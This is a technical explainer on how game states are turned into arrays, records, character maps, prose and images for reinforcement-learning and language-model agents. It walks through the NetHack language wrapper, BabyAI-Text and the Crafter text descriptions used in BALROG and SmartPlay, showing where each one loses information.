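# Text, structured and image observations for language-model and reinforcement-learning agents

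## The forms an observation can take

In reinforcement learning and in tests of language models on games, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about a simulated world and replies with an action. The simulator keeps a complete record of that world, called the state, including the position of every wall, the contents of every box and the player's remaining health. The simulator computes an observation from the state and sends it to the agent, which almost never receives the state itself. An observation may consist of numbers, text or a picture. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

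Designers have to decide what an observation contains and how it looks. In *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Madureira and Schlangen (2020) call this choice a modern form of feature engineering, the practice of picking a system's input variables by hand. They survey systems that use text as the state, and complain that some papers define the input unclearly or give little reason for choosing it.

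### State, observation and renderer

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define Minigrid, a library of small two-dimensional grid worlds, as a tuple (X, A, O, T, R, Ω, γ). X, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations. The transition function T : X × A → X gives the next state, R : X × A → ℝ gives the reward, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, discounts later rewards. Ω : X → O is the observation function, and a renderer is a program that computes it. A researcher can replace Ω without changing T or R, so the agent plays the same game with different observations.

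A state in this model must have the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Observations often lack this property. By default, a Minigrid agent receives only a 7 × 7 block of cells in front of it, so it has to remember a key that it passed ten steps ago and can no longer see. A policy network can do this with recurrent memory. A language model can do it if its harness (the code that turns observations into prompts and replies into actions) keeps earlier observations in the prompt.

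An observation's format does not determine how much of the world it covers. *Minari* (2026) describes a shared collection of reinforcement-learning datasets that includes two versions of every level of the instruction-following game BabyAI, one with the agent's partial view and one with the full grid.

### One state in five forms

An example grid is four cells wide and three high, with x counted from the left and y from the top, both starting at 0. The agent stands at (0, 1), faces east and carries nothing. A yellow key is at (1, 0). A wall fills the column x = 2 except at (2, 1), where there is a locked yellow door. The other cells are empty, and the agent has not yet moved.

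An observation can be an integer array. Minigrid's format uses three numbers for each cell: the type of object, its colour and, for doors, whether it is open (0), closed (1) or locked (2). The Farama Foundation, which maintains Minigrid, lists the codes in *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*. An empty cell is 1, a wall 2, a door 4, a key 5 and the agent 10. Among the colours, red is 0, yellow 4 and grey 5. In the full-grid version, the agent's third number is its heading, where 0 means east.

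```
(1,0,0)   (5,4,0)  (2,5,0)  (1,0,0)
(10,0,0)  (1,0,0)  (4,4,2)  (1,0,0)
(1,0,0)   (1,0,0)  (2,5,0)  (1,0,0)
```

*RIDE* (2020), a paper on exploration in such worlds, attributes the compact code to a wish to save space and speed up training.

A record of named fields can hold the same scene:

```
{"size": [4, 3], "steps_taken": 0,
 "agent": {"position": [0, 1], "facing": "east", "carrying": null},
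 "key":   {"position": [1, 0], "colour": "yellow"},
 "door":  {"position": [2, 1], "colour": "yellow", "status": "locked"},
 "walls": [[2, 0], [2, 2]]}
```

Arrays and records are structured observations because every value has a fixed place or name and a fixed type. A character map, often called an ASCII map, keeps the layout and uses one text character for each cell. Here, `>` is the agent facing east, `K` a key, `D` a door, `#` a wall and `.` an empty cell.

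```
.K#.
>.D.
..#.
```

A template description fills fixed sentence patterns, in this case "You see a (object) (location)", with locations relative to the agent:

```
You see a yellow key 1 step forward and 1 step to the left.
You see a locked yellow door 2 steps forward.
You see a wall 2 steps forward and 1 step to the left.
You see a wall 2 steps forward and 1 step to the right.
```

The image, in Minigrid's style, has a red triangle at the left edge of the middle row, pointing right. A small yellow key lies diagonally above it. A grey wall with a yellow door in the middle separates off the last strip of floor. A drawn detail, such as a keyhole, has to show that the door is locked. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* draws eight pixels per cell by default, so this picture is 32 × 24 pixels, or 2,304 colour values, compared with 36 integers for the array.

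Minigrid's default observation has a field called "image" that contains object codes, not pixel colours. The name can be confusing because the Farama Foundation's BabyAI documentation gives the field's type as 7 × 7 × 3 values between 0 and 255, which is also the format of a tiny colour picture. *RIDE* calls the same input a "visual observation".

### Lossless and lossy rendering

A renderer Ω is lossless if no two states produce the same observation. Some decoder D can then recover the state, with D(Ω(x)) = x for every x. The renderer is lossy if Ω(x) = Ω(x′) for some pair of different states x and x′.

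By this strict standard, only the record above is lossless. The other four forms omit the step counter, which affects the reward. In the Farama Foundation's key-and-door task, the reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps). The array also omits what the agent carries, so once the agent picks up the key, the triple (5,4,0) becomes (1,0,0) and the array matches that of a world that never had a key. In the character map, `D` stands for any door, whatever its colour and whether or not it is locked. Rotating the whole scene by ninety degrees, or making the grid ten columns wide instead of four, would not change the sentences.

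Whether a loss matters depends on the game. If every door is yellow, a map without colours loses no information about doors. The compass direction missing from the sentences is also harmless if the only moves are to turn and to step forward. A loss does harm when the renderer gives the same observation for states that call for different actions. One of Minigrid's wrappers does this by replacing each cell's codes with x, y and the type of object. The door in the example becomes (2, 1, 4) whether it is open, closed or locked, so an agent cannot tell from this array whether to fetch the key or walk straight through.

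A later processing step cannot restore information that an earlier one removed. This applies to language wrappers, the code that researchers place around an existing game to replace its observations with text. BabyAI-Text, the wrapper in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), turns the agent's partial view into sentences. However well written, those sentences cannot describe a key that lies outside the view.

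In published renderers, as in the toy example, different forms of the same observation carry different information. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a benchmark of 37 grid tasks, produces five forms of every state at once. Berseth warns that they are not equivalent in information, since the slanted, three-dimensional-looking pictures can hide some tiles. The text forms also differ. In the paper's example, the agent is at (1, 4) in a room of 11 × 11 cells and the goal is at (9, 7). The prose version places the goal "to your right (11 steps)". Only nine cells lie to the agent's right, so the figure must be the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances (8 + 3), and several cells fit the description. The record for the same state gives the exact coordinates, but it lists no walls and omits that the doors are closed, which the prose includes.

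### How agents take in an observation

A language model takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are often pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. Arrays and records can be input the same way if someone prints them as text and explains their codes. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) does this for language-model agents that write control programs for Minigrid. The prompt includes a legend of the integer codes and a worked example in which [5, 2, 0] stands for a key.

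A map is awkward to represent as a text sequence because vertically adjacent cells are separated in the text. In the character map above, the cell directly below the key comes five characters later, counting the line break. In a map eighty columns wide, it would come eighty-one characters later. Tokenizers can also merge neighbouring characters, so a token may not correspond to one cell. Describing the map in sentences avoids the need to work out positions from the layout, but takes more tokens. The words also carry associations the model learned in earlier training, including the useful one that keys open locked doors.

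A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. In a common design, the model cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a vector, and processes these vectors together with those of the text tokens. Because the patch size is part of the model's design, a patch may cover several cells of a game or cut one in half.

A reinforcement-learning policy that starts from random weights has no such associations. It learns from rewards how to respond to cells that contain a 5, for example. The baseline in *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) uses one recurrent network to process the written instruction, a convolutional network (a type that scans a grid for local patterns) to process the array together with the instruction, and a second recurrent network as memory. The same network can also learn from demonstrations. Either way, what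 it learns about the codes applies only to the renderer used in training.

It is hard to measure how far such learning carries over to another form of observation. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues trained a policy in Minigrid to go to a named object, then copied parts of it into a policy for the same task in Miniworld, a three-dimensional world that the agent sees as a colour picture from its own position. Compared with training from scratch, copying the part that estimates future reward raised the area under the learning curve by 4.0 per cent. Copying the part that chooses actions lowered it by 8.9 per cent, or by 20.7 per cent when the instruction encoder was copied too. The standard deviations for these two decreases were about 14 percentage points, and the worlds differ in geometry as well as rendering, so this is weak evidence about rendering alone.

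Berseth matches forms to agents in the conventional way: maps and prose for language models; records for language models and hand-written programs; pictures for VLMs, convolutional policies and people; and arrays for reinforcement learning and programs. The observations can then be processed further. For example, Agentick's reinforcement-learning baseline shrinks the pictures from 512 × 512 to 84 × 84 pixels and removes the colour, so a gold key differs from a red one only in brightness.

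### Information kept and information extracted

Any comparison of two renderings therefore involves two questions. What information does each rendering keep? And how easily can this particular agent extract it?

If Minigrid's observation array contains no lock status for a door, no amount of training or reasoning will recover it from that array. Another wrapper changes the format without losing information. It replaces the three integers of each cell with twenty zeros and ones: eleven positions for the type of object, six for the colour and three for the door's status. The locked yellow door (4,4,2) becomes a row with ones at positions 4, 15 and 19, counting from zero. The two codes are still different inputs for a neural network, because it does arithmetic on the integers, which put a key (5) between a door (4) and a ball (6), an order that means nothing in the game. Researchers call what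 a given class of limited predictors can get out of an observation its usable information, and it can differ between two lossless renderings.

When an agent plays better from text than from pictures, the text may have contained facts that the pictures lacked, or the agent may be better at reading text. An experimenter has to check both possibilities.

### The games

Most of the evidence comes from a few games. Berseth lists six that BALROG, a benchmark for language models and vision-language models, presents as text and images: NetHack, MiniHack, BabyAI, Crafter, Baba Is AI and TextWorld.

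NetHack is a dungeon-exploration game that generates new levels for each playthrough and hides what the player has not discovered. Players traditionally see the dungeon as a map made of text characters. The game's research interface, the NetHack Learning Environment, supplies 21 × 79 arrays of object codes, characters and colours, along with arrays for the player's statistics, the current message and the inventory. MiniHack lets researchers build smaller tasks with the same engine.

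BabyAI sets tasks in Minigrid through instructions such as "put a ball next to the blue door". Its native observation is an integer array of 7 × 7 × 3 plus the instruction as text, and the current version adds the agent's heading. (*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* gives the array as 6 × 6.)

Crafter is a survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay fed and alive. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), the agent's only input is a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. The image shows 9 × 7 cells of the 64 × 64-cell world, with the inventory underneath, so each cell is about seven pixels wide. At night the game narrows the view and adds noise. The program also stores a map of object codes and exact inventory counts, but the agent is not allowed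 to see them.

Baba Is AI is based on the puzzle game Baba Is You. The rules are spelled out on the board in word blocks, and the player can change them by pushing the blocks. For example, breaking up "wall is stop" makes walls passable. The state is a grid of objects and words, which the original game shows as a picture.

TextWorld generates text adventures, in which the player types commands to move between rooms and handle objects. Its observations are already prose, so it needs no wrapper to convert them to text.

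## How the NetHack language wrapper writes its descriptions

The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) gives programs the contents of the game's terminal screen as arrays. *A NetHack Learning Environment Language Wrapper for Autonomous Agents* (Goodger, Vamplew and colleagues, 2023) presents a wrapper that replaces the arrays with text and lets the agent act by sending words. It works for NetHack and MiniHack. BALROG and several other studies take their text from this wrapper, so its wording limits what the language models in those studies can know about the dungeon.

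### From arrays to text

The wrapper sits between the agent and the game. After each action, it converts the game's new arrays into five pieces of text for the agent. The package documentation, PyPI's *Nethack Learning Environment Language Wrapper*, lists six input arrays and five output fields, which the table pairs by content.

| Input array | Contents | Output field |
|---|---|---|
| `glyphs` | 21 × 79 object codes | `text_glyphs`: the surroundings |
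| `tty_chars` | 24 × 80 characters, the whole screen | `text_message`: the current message and any open menu |
| `blstats` | numbers from the status lines | `text_blstats`: the player's statistics |
| `inv_letters`, `inv_strs` | letters and names of carried items | `text_inventory`: the inventory |
| `tty_cursor` | coordinates of the cursor | `text_cursor`: the thing under the cursor |

The size of the object-code grid comes from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the same arrays in MiniHack and warns that the choice of arrays can make a task much easier or harder. The screen size comes from a table of NLE's arrays on GitHub.

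The wrapper needs the object codes because each one belongs to only one kind of thing, whereas a character on the screen can stand for many. For example, a `d` may be a hostile jackal or the player's own dog. For *diff History for Neural Language Agents*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) wanted recorded games in words, but the existing collections store only the terminal screen, which makes it difficult to generate descriptions. They had to record new games with the full arrays.

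The wrapper loses little information when it converts the statistics, inventory and message to text, but it simplifies the surroundings much more. The statistics become lines such as `HP:10/10`, `Hunger:Not Hungry` and `Position:48|2`, which gives the player's exact coordinates. Each inventory line has a letter and a description, as in `b: 6 uncursed food rations`.

The wrapper also converts the agent's actions from words such as `wait`, `apply` or `north` into the numbers that NLE uses for key presses. In the task NetHackChallenge-v0, for example, `wait` becomes 17. The agent can reply with the keys themselves instead, so `h` has the same effect as `west`, and Control-D the same effect as `kick`. Researchers can switch this conversion off and send the numbers directly.

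The observations the wrapper receives from NLE already lack some information. *Revisiting the NetHack Learning Environment* argues that NLE's limits on observations and actions put much of the game's complexity out of an agent's reach.

### Distances, directions and order

The documentation includes a small room and its description. The player, `@`, is in the top row of the floor. The room also has a dog (`d`), an egg (`%`), a ring (`=`), a closed door (`+`) in the bottom wall and an open doorway at the left end of the player's row.

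```
---------
.....@.%|
|...d...|
|.......|
|=......|
----+----
```

The developers do not define the distance words, but anyone can count the cells in their example.

| Thing | Position relative to the player | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| tame little dog | 1 left, 1 down | adjacent southwest |
| egg | 2 right | very near east |
| right-hand wall | 3 right | near east |
| closed door | 1 left, 4 down | near southsouthwest |
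| black onyx ring | 4 left, 3 down | near westsouthwest |
| doorway | 5 left | near west |

If a diagonal move counts as one step, "adjacent" means one step away, "very near" means two, and "near" means three to five. "Far" begins somewhere beyond that, and descriptions of larger areas also use "very far". A dungeon level can be 79 columns wide, so "far" and "very far" cover most of it.

The wrapper uses sixteen direction words. The eight plain ones, such as "west" and "southwest", appear to be for things exactly on a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line from the player, with the eight compound ones covering everything in between. The ring, for example, lies about 37 degrees below due west and is described as "westsouthwest", although it would be "southwest" if the words divided the compass into sixteen equal parts. The distinction is useful in NetHack because a thrown dagger flies only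 along those eight lines, so it could hit a monster that is "near west" but not one that is "near westsouthwest".

The description names every object, creature and door in the room but leaves out the floor and most of the walls. It mentions only seven of the 24 wall and corner cells on the map, each on one of the eight straight lines from the player. A reader has to infer from these points that the room is a rectangle.

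The wrapper puts things with the same name and the same distance word on one line and joins their directions, as in "horizontal wall adjacent north, northeast, and northwest". Things at different distances get separate lines, so the documentation's other sample has two lines about closed doors, one for a door that is "far" and one for a door that is "very near". The lines run from the farthest things to the nearest. Within one distance, both samples go clockwise from north.

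### Two rooms with the same description

Suppose a jackal enters the room from the documentation on the left side. In the two versions below, the jackal is the `d` in the player's row. In room B, the ring has also moved up one cell.

```
  Room A           Room B

---------        ---------
..d..@.%|        .d...@.%|
|...d...|        |...d...|
|.......|        |=......|
|=......|        |.......|
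----+----        ----+----
```

Judging by the pattern in the samples, the wrapper is a lossy renderer, since it produces the same text for both rooms. The jackal is "near west" in both, although it is three cells away in room A and four in room B. The ring is "near westsouthwest" in both because each of its positions lies between due west and the diagonal.

This loss is harmless to a player who wants the ring, because a shortest route in either room begins with two steps southwest. After those steps, the wrapper describes the ring as "very near westsouthwest" in room A and "very near west" in room B, so the player can tell the rooms apart before having to move differently in them.

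The jackal's distance matters sooner. A jackal moves as fast as an unburdened player. A player who stands still and throws darts can throw twice in room A before the jackal is adjacent, and three times in room B. The tourist in the documentation has 22 darts and only 10 hit points, so one more throw can determine whether the player should keep throwing or back away. The same uncertainty about distance affects a player trying to reach and close a door before a monster arrives.

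Imprecise directions cause the most trouble in boulder puzzles. In MiniHack's Boxoban tasks, the player has to push four boulders onto four fountains, and a boulder pushed against a wall or into a corner may be stuck permanently. If the wrapper describes both a boulder and a fountain as "near eastsoutheast", they may or may not be in the same row. Pushing the boulder east solves part of the puzzle if they share a row, but may ruin it if they don't. The text of a single turn doesn't show which is the case, though the player can learn more by walking around and watching how the descriptions change.

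### Speed and a trained agent

The package includes a small transformer agent trained by reinforcement learning to play NetHack from the wrapper's text. In the documentation for version 0.1.3, the developers report a reward of 730 after 700 million frames. Training ran at about 4,000 frames per second on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card, so it took roughly two days. On the PyPI page for version 0.1.1, they report the same reward after one billion frames, at about 5,000 frames per second.

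These figures show that a network can learn something from the text at a practical speed. The developers report no result for a similar network trained on the original arrays, so we can't tell whether text is better or worse. The frame rate also includes the time spent training the network, so it doesn't show how long the wrapper takes to write the descriptions.

### BALROG adds a map

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, use the wrapper to test general language models with no special training on its text. They write that NetHack is "not meant to be played with language only", so they add a map drawn in characters to the benchmark's language-only track, which has no pictures, for both NetHack and MiniHack. In the vision-language track, the model receives a picture of the dungeon in coloured tiles alongside the prose.

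The map resolves the ambiguity in the two rooms above, because a model can count the cells between `@` and the jackal. The prose is still useful, since the map shows the jackal and the dog as the same letter and the black onyx ring only as `=`. To use both, the model has to match the prose to the map. For example, it can work out that the `d` diagonally below the player is the "tame little dog" and that the other `d` must be the jackal.

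The prompt opens with the list of commands and a short explanation of each, with tips such as going down only while standing on the stairs. It also explains how to answer the game's follow-up questions. After `eat`, for instance, the model must choose an item by replying with a single inventory letter. Paglieri and colleagues also advise the model to read the description carefully and look at the map or image before deciding where to move. The rest of the prompt is a chat in which observations are the user's messages and actions are the model's replies. If a reply is not a valid action, the harness notifies the model and carries out a default action instead.

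A NetHack game can take tens of thousands of turns, and a complete record would not fit into the prompt. BALROG keeps a history of 16 observations in all its games, and for NetHack it also shortens the old ones. It keeps the game's message and the prose description of the surroundings, which Paglieri and colleagues consider important in the long term. It includes the statistics and the inventory only for the current turn, partly to stop the prompt from growing too long. Taken literally, this rule also drops old maps. That would lose little information about the current level, because NetHack's map still shows the places the player has already explored.

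Dropping the old statistics removes the player's past coordinates, so the prompt no longer gives the position from which each old description's directions start. If the text mentioned a fountain "near east" ten turns ago, the model has to retrace its movements to find it again from the history. Its past actions are still in the prompt, but commands such as `far east` move the player an unstated number of cells. Old hit-point totals are also removed, so the prompt may show that the player has 6 hit points left but not that it had 14 three turns earlier, unless the messages reveal the damage.

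The text that BALROG's models received may also differ in detail from the samples in the original documentation, because the project's file list includes a modified version of the language wrapper.

### Text scores in later work

Scores for prompted language models playing NetHack "in text" usually come from runs that give the model both prose and a map. In the most recent large comparison, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way. They used the wrapper to produce the prose and a character map, and arranged these in a chat with a limited history, as in BALROG.

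Their experiment varied the actions and kept the observation format fixed. With ordinary commands such as single steps, the models averaged 0.69 per cent on BALROG's progress scale, where 100 per cent means winning the game. With a library of 78 ready-made skills, such as `explore` and `fight_melee`, they averaged 1.98 per cent. Each skill is a Python program that reads the game's structured data directly, so it does not depend on words like "near". The skills may have helped partly because the models no longer had to work out the geometry themselves, but the experiment cannot separate this from the skills' other advantages, such as leaving the model fewer decisions to make.

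Prose of this kind also appears in research on memory. The code in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) extracts the directions of walls, doors and stairs from the part of an agent's input between the heading "language observation" and a line that begins with "cursor:". The code does not show whether the agent also receives a map.

Agents trained on the wrapper's text can play without a map. The wrapper's developers trained one such agent, and Piterbarg and colleagues trained others. Piterbarg and colleagues had AutoAscend, a hand-written program, play 10,000 games and recorded its actions together with the wrapper's text. They then trained GPT-2, a language model with 127 million parameters (very small by current standards), on 500,000 excerpts of these games to predict AutoAscend's next action.

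The result depended heavily on how Piterbarg and colleagues wrote the history. When each past observation appeared in full, the model's average game score was 31. In a second version, only the oldest observation appeared in full, and each later one became a list of the lines that had changed, produced with `diff`, a standard tool for comparing text files. The average score rose to 1,885. With twice as much training data it reached 2,766, about the same as the best neural network at the time, which had learned from about 1,800 times as many of AutoAscend's actions. These scores are game points, so they can't be compared with BALROG's percentages, but they show that the wrapper's coarse prose contains enough information for much better play than the first model managed.

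The lists of changes describe the same events as the full observations but are much shorter. The best model with full observations used 8 past steps and the best with changes used 15, so a longer memory may account for part of the improvement. The same method made observations longer in BabyAI-Text, the wrapper for BabyAI, where the text changes almost completely from one step to the next. Piterbarg and colleagues attribute the contrast to the much greater detail in a NetHack state. The NetHack wrapper's vague distance words probably contribute too, because something four cells away is often still "near" after the player moves, so its line stays the same. BabyAI-Text gives exact numbers of steps, which change with a single move forward.

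## How BabyAI and Crafter are put into sentences

The wrappers researchers use to put BabyAI and Crafter into text are selective, although they could describe every visible cell on every turn. A player in either game sees only a few dozen cells at a time, far fewer than a NetHack level contains. BabyAI-Text gives exact positions but shortens its descriptions of walls and doors. The original Crafter wrapper mentions only the nearest object of each type.

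### BabyAI-Text

Carta, Romac and colleagues built BabyAI-Text for *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, in which they train a language model by letting it play. They kept BabyAI's grid, tasks and rewards, and replaced only the observation. Their renderer fills three sentence patterns with the contents of the agent's partial view:

```
You see a (object) (location)
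You see a(n) open/closed door (location)
You carry a (object)
```

The first pattern covers keys, balls, boxes and walls. Each object except a wall is described by one of six colours followed by a noun. The location is given in steps left or right, steps forward, or both. In one of the paper's examples, a yellow box is "2 steps left and 1 step forward".

These directions depend on the way the agent is facing. If the agent turns left, the same box is 2 steps forward and 1 step right. If it turns right instead, the box is behind it and outside the view, so the sentence about the box disappears. The renderer's vocabulary doesn't include "behind", and the agent has to remember what it has turned away from.

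The text also omits the compass heading, which BabyAI supplies as a separate number from 0 to 3. This matters in levels such as the Farama Foundation's *Synth Loc*, where an instruction can identify an object by its location relative to the agent's starting position, as well as by its colour. After a turn, "on your left" in the instruction and "left" in the observation are different directions, so the agent has to keep track of its turns to connect them.

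The number of steps in a description can differ from the number of actions needed to pick up the object. An object "1 step forward" is in the cell directly in front of the agent, so the agent can pick it up without moving. An object "3 steps right" takes one turn, two moves and then the pick-up. BALROG, which uses BabyAI-Text for five of its tasks, makes this harder to work out, because the prompt that Paglieri and colleagues print describes "pick up" as picking up the object "below you". A model that took this literally would try to walk onto the object, which an agent in BabyAI cannot do.

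Each pattern leaves something out:

- **Walls.** The renderer gives only the point of a wall closest to the agent. A wall "2 steps forward" could be one cell long or six. This does little harm in BabyAI, where the rooms are square and doors connect them, but in a maze the same sentence would hide the openings.
- **Doors.** The array distinguishes open, closed and locked doors, and the pattern has only "open" and "closed". If the program follows the pattern, an agent finds out that a door is locked by trying to open it. The pattern also has no place for a colour. The program probably adds one, because Carta and colleagues include doors among the coloured objects, and nobody could carry out "open the yellow door" without knowing which door is yellow.
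- **Carried objects.** There is no sentence for empty hands, so the agent has to infer this from the missing line.

The program may differ from the published patterns. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for BALROG's version of BabyAI that tells a model to always report whether a door is open, closed or locked. A model can do this reliably only if the text contains the word "locked". The prompt also explains that "1 step forward" refers to the direction the agent is facing, whatever the compass direction.

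*PriorZero* (2026) uses a different renderer for BabyAI, the AgentGym server, which converts the 7 × 7 × 3 array into text, and its agent chooses from higher-level actions. A language model receives the text unchanged, while a world model, which predicts what will happen next, receives it through an encoder that accepts at most 512 tokens. The world model could therefore miss the end of a longer description that the language model receives in full. Because renderers differ, a score for BabyAI "in text" means little without the name of the renderer.

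### The nearest object of each type in Crafter

Crafter gives its agents an image, so a wrapper that describes the game in text has to get its facts from elsewhere in the program. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) does this for Crafter as part of a benchmark of six games. Its sample observation starts with the player's last action, a move west. Each type of object then gets its own line, such as "water 5 steps to your south-west", with similar lines for grass 1 step to the west and sand 4 steps to the south-west. The next line names what the player is facing (grass, in this case), followed by four status values, such as `health: 9/9`, and the inventory. The observation uses compass directions, so they stay the same when the player turns. The line about the faced cell is necessary because the action `Do`, which gathers materials and hits creatures, affects only that cell.

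BALROG reuses this wrapper and some of the text around it. The manual in *SmartPlay* and BALROG's list of achievements both misspell "Collect Sapling" as "Collect Sampling". The sample in BALROG's paper includes the line "tree 3 steps to your north-west".

The wrapper gets its facts from Crafter's stored map of object codes. It goes through the types of object on the visible part of the map, finds the nearest example of each, and adds the horizontal and vertical distances. A tree 3 steps to the north-west can therefore be in either of two places:

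```
Map A      Map B

. T .      . . .
. . .      T . .
. . @      . . @
```

The tree is 1 step west and 2 steps north in map A, and 2 steps west and 1 step north in map B. The number of possible cells depends on the distance. Because the player stands in the middle of the 9 × 7 visible cells, a visible object is at most 4 cells away horizontally and 3 vertically. For any of the four diagonal directions, this gives:

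| Steps in the text | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that fit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the *SmartPlay* sample, the lines for water and sand each fit three cells, so together they fit nine arrangements. A line with a single direction, such as "grass 1 steps to your west", fits only one cell.

On open ground, this ambiguity does not slow the player down. One step west is the right first move in both maps, and the player can then tell them apart because the next observation puts the tree "2 steps to your north" in map A and "2 steps to your north-west" in map B.

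Leaving out all but the nearest object of each type does more damage. If one zombie is 2 steps east of the player and another is 3 steps west, the text mentions only the eastern one, and a player who flees west runs into the other. In a tunnel with stone to the north, south and west and a free path to the east, the player gets one line for the stone and one for the path. If the player is facing the stone already mentioned, two of the four neighbouring cells remain unknown.

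Wu and colleagues use a different method for Minecraft, another game in their benchmark. The program groups connected blocks of the same type and gives each group its own line, with its distance and its share of the screen. Two separate clumps of leaves, for example, get two lines. In Crafter, the same method would report both zombies as long as they were not next to each other.

Even so, people can play Crafter well from this text. Three people who knew the game and the interface, including some of the researchers, each played one game through *SmartPlay*. They scored 2,680 on average, compared with 846 for the best model, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Each step adds the number of achievements unlocked so far to the score, so it rewards quick progress and long survival. Three games are a small sample, but a gap this large suggests that the 2023 models missed much that they could have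 worked out from the descriptions.

### Objects hidden at night

The darkness and noise in Crafter's night-time picture probably do not affect the text. In BALROG's `iclbench.environments.crafter` package, the functions that describe the surroundings, the player's status and the inventory take only `info`, the extra data that the game returns alongside the picture. This data includes the map of object codes. Darkening the picture does not change that map, so the text should still include a zombie that can't be seen in the picture.

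The functions' names and inputs support this conclusion, but comparing the picture and the text from the same night-time turn would be a stronger test. If the conclusion is right, language models have an advantage over pixel-only agents at night, when the manual in *SmartPlay* advises players to shelter from monsters.

### SPRING and the Crafter scoreboard

This way of describing Crafter comes from *SPRING* (2023), an earlier paper with the same first author as *SmartPlay*. Its agent, also called SPRING, uses GPT-4 to play Crafter without any training in the game. The agent's descriptor represents the scene as a set of triples (object, distance, direction), keeps the closest object of each kind, and writes one line for each object kept.

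Before play begins, GPT-4 extracts information about the game from the source text of Hafner's paper on Crafter. On each turn, it receives this information with the scene description and answers a fixed set of questions, with later ones building on earlier answers. The final answer determines the action.

The *Crafter* page on PyPI has separate score tables for agents that use only the game's picture and rewards and for agents with "external knowledge", such as SPRING. The rows below come from both tables.

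| Agent | Extra help listed | Steps of experience | Score (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | life experience | 0 | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| SPRING | language model, scene description, Crafter paper | 0 | 27.3 | 12.3 |
| Achievement Distillation | reward structure | 1 million | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| Curious Replay | none | 1 million | 19.4 | not given |
| DreamerV3 | none | 1 million | 14.5 | 11.7 |
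| ELLM | language model, scene description | 5 million | not given | 6.0 |

SPRING has the highest score of any program in these tables, but Achievement Distillation has a slightly higher reward. The reward is roughly the number of achievements unlocked per game, with small adjustments for health. The score also depends on how evenly an agent's successes are spread over the 22 achievements. If sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the program in Hafner's repository computes

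S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1.

For example, an agent that unlocks the same eleven achievements in every game and no others scores √101 − 1, or about 9 per cent, while an agent that unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half its games scores 50 per cent. Both unlock eleven per game on average. DreamerV3's reward is within the margin of error of SPRING's, but its score is about half as high. SPRING seems to unlock a wider range of achievements across games without unlocking many more in a single game.

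The scoreboard's success rates cover all the games in an agent's million steps of training, including the early ones in which it acts almost at random. These games lower the agent's average in the comparison with SPRING, which has no such early games.

The agents also receive different observations. An agent that plays from pixels has to learn what iron looks like, whereas SPRING receives the word "iron" with a distance and a direction. No two rows differ only in their observations, so we can't tell from the table how much the scene description contributed. ELLM, a reinforcement-learning agent that uses a language model to suggest goals, also gets a scene description, but its reward is only 6.0 after five million steps.

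SPRING also gives GPT-4 information extracted from Hafner's paper, which Wu and colleagues report greatly improves its play. GPT-4 already knew a lot about Crafter, too. In *Mars* (2024), it correctly answered 81 per cent of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game.

Changing the model can matter as much as any change to the text. *AgentKit* (2024) reran SPRING with GPT-4-turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, and obtained a much lower reward. AgentKit's own agent scored 80 per cent above that rerun and about the same as the original SPRING, which had a reward of 12.3. This implies a reward of roughly 7 for the rerun. The paper suggests that GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning and that its more consistent answers made it more likely to get stuck.

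### Diagonal moves that Crafter does not have

In June 2025, Bartłomiej Cupiał, a maintainer and lead author of the BALROG benchmark, proposed changes to the code of its Crafter wrapper. Pull request 55 (BartekCupial, 2025) describes two problems.

The first is the limit of one object per type. Cupiał traces it to a call to `np.unique`, which returns each distinct value in an array once. The wrapper applies this function to the map of object codes, so it loops over object types rather than individual objects. He writes that this makes planning difficult in mines surrounded by stone and in fights with several enemies.

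The second problem is the wording of directions. When the text placed a tree "5 steps north-east", models tried to move north-east, which is a valid command in NetHack (`northeast`) but not in Crafter. BALROG's *Source code for iclbench.environments.crafter* lists only `Move West`, `Move East`, `Move North` and `Move South` as moves, and the prompt states that only the listed actions are valid. If a model outputs a diagonal move, BALROG runs its default action instead, and the model loses the turn.

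Cupiał added two switches. `unique_items` controls whether the text lists only the closest object of each type or every object. `precise_location` changes "5 steps to your south-west" to "1 step south and 4 steps west". With every object listed at its exact position, the text could reproduce the visible part of the map, but including every patch of grass would take up to 62 lines per turn, or 992 in BALROG's history of 16 observations.

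Cupiał's overview gives reasons for the changes but no scores with and without them. A higher score with `precise_location` would be hard to interpret, since the switch both identifies the exact cell and removes a phrase that looks like a command. A third wording, such as "5 steps away, partly south and partly west", could separate these effects, because it leaves the cell as uncertain as before but does not suggest a diagonal move.

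The same confusion may occur in BabyAI, where an agent has to turn before it can move sideways. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that checks a model's proposed actions before they reach the game. Its documentation notes that "go left" and "go right", with or without a number of steps, are not valid actions in Minigrid. Models may be turning a location such as "3 steps right" into a command, or they may have picked up these phrases from other games.

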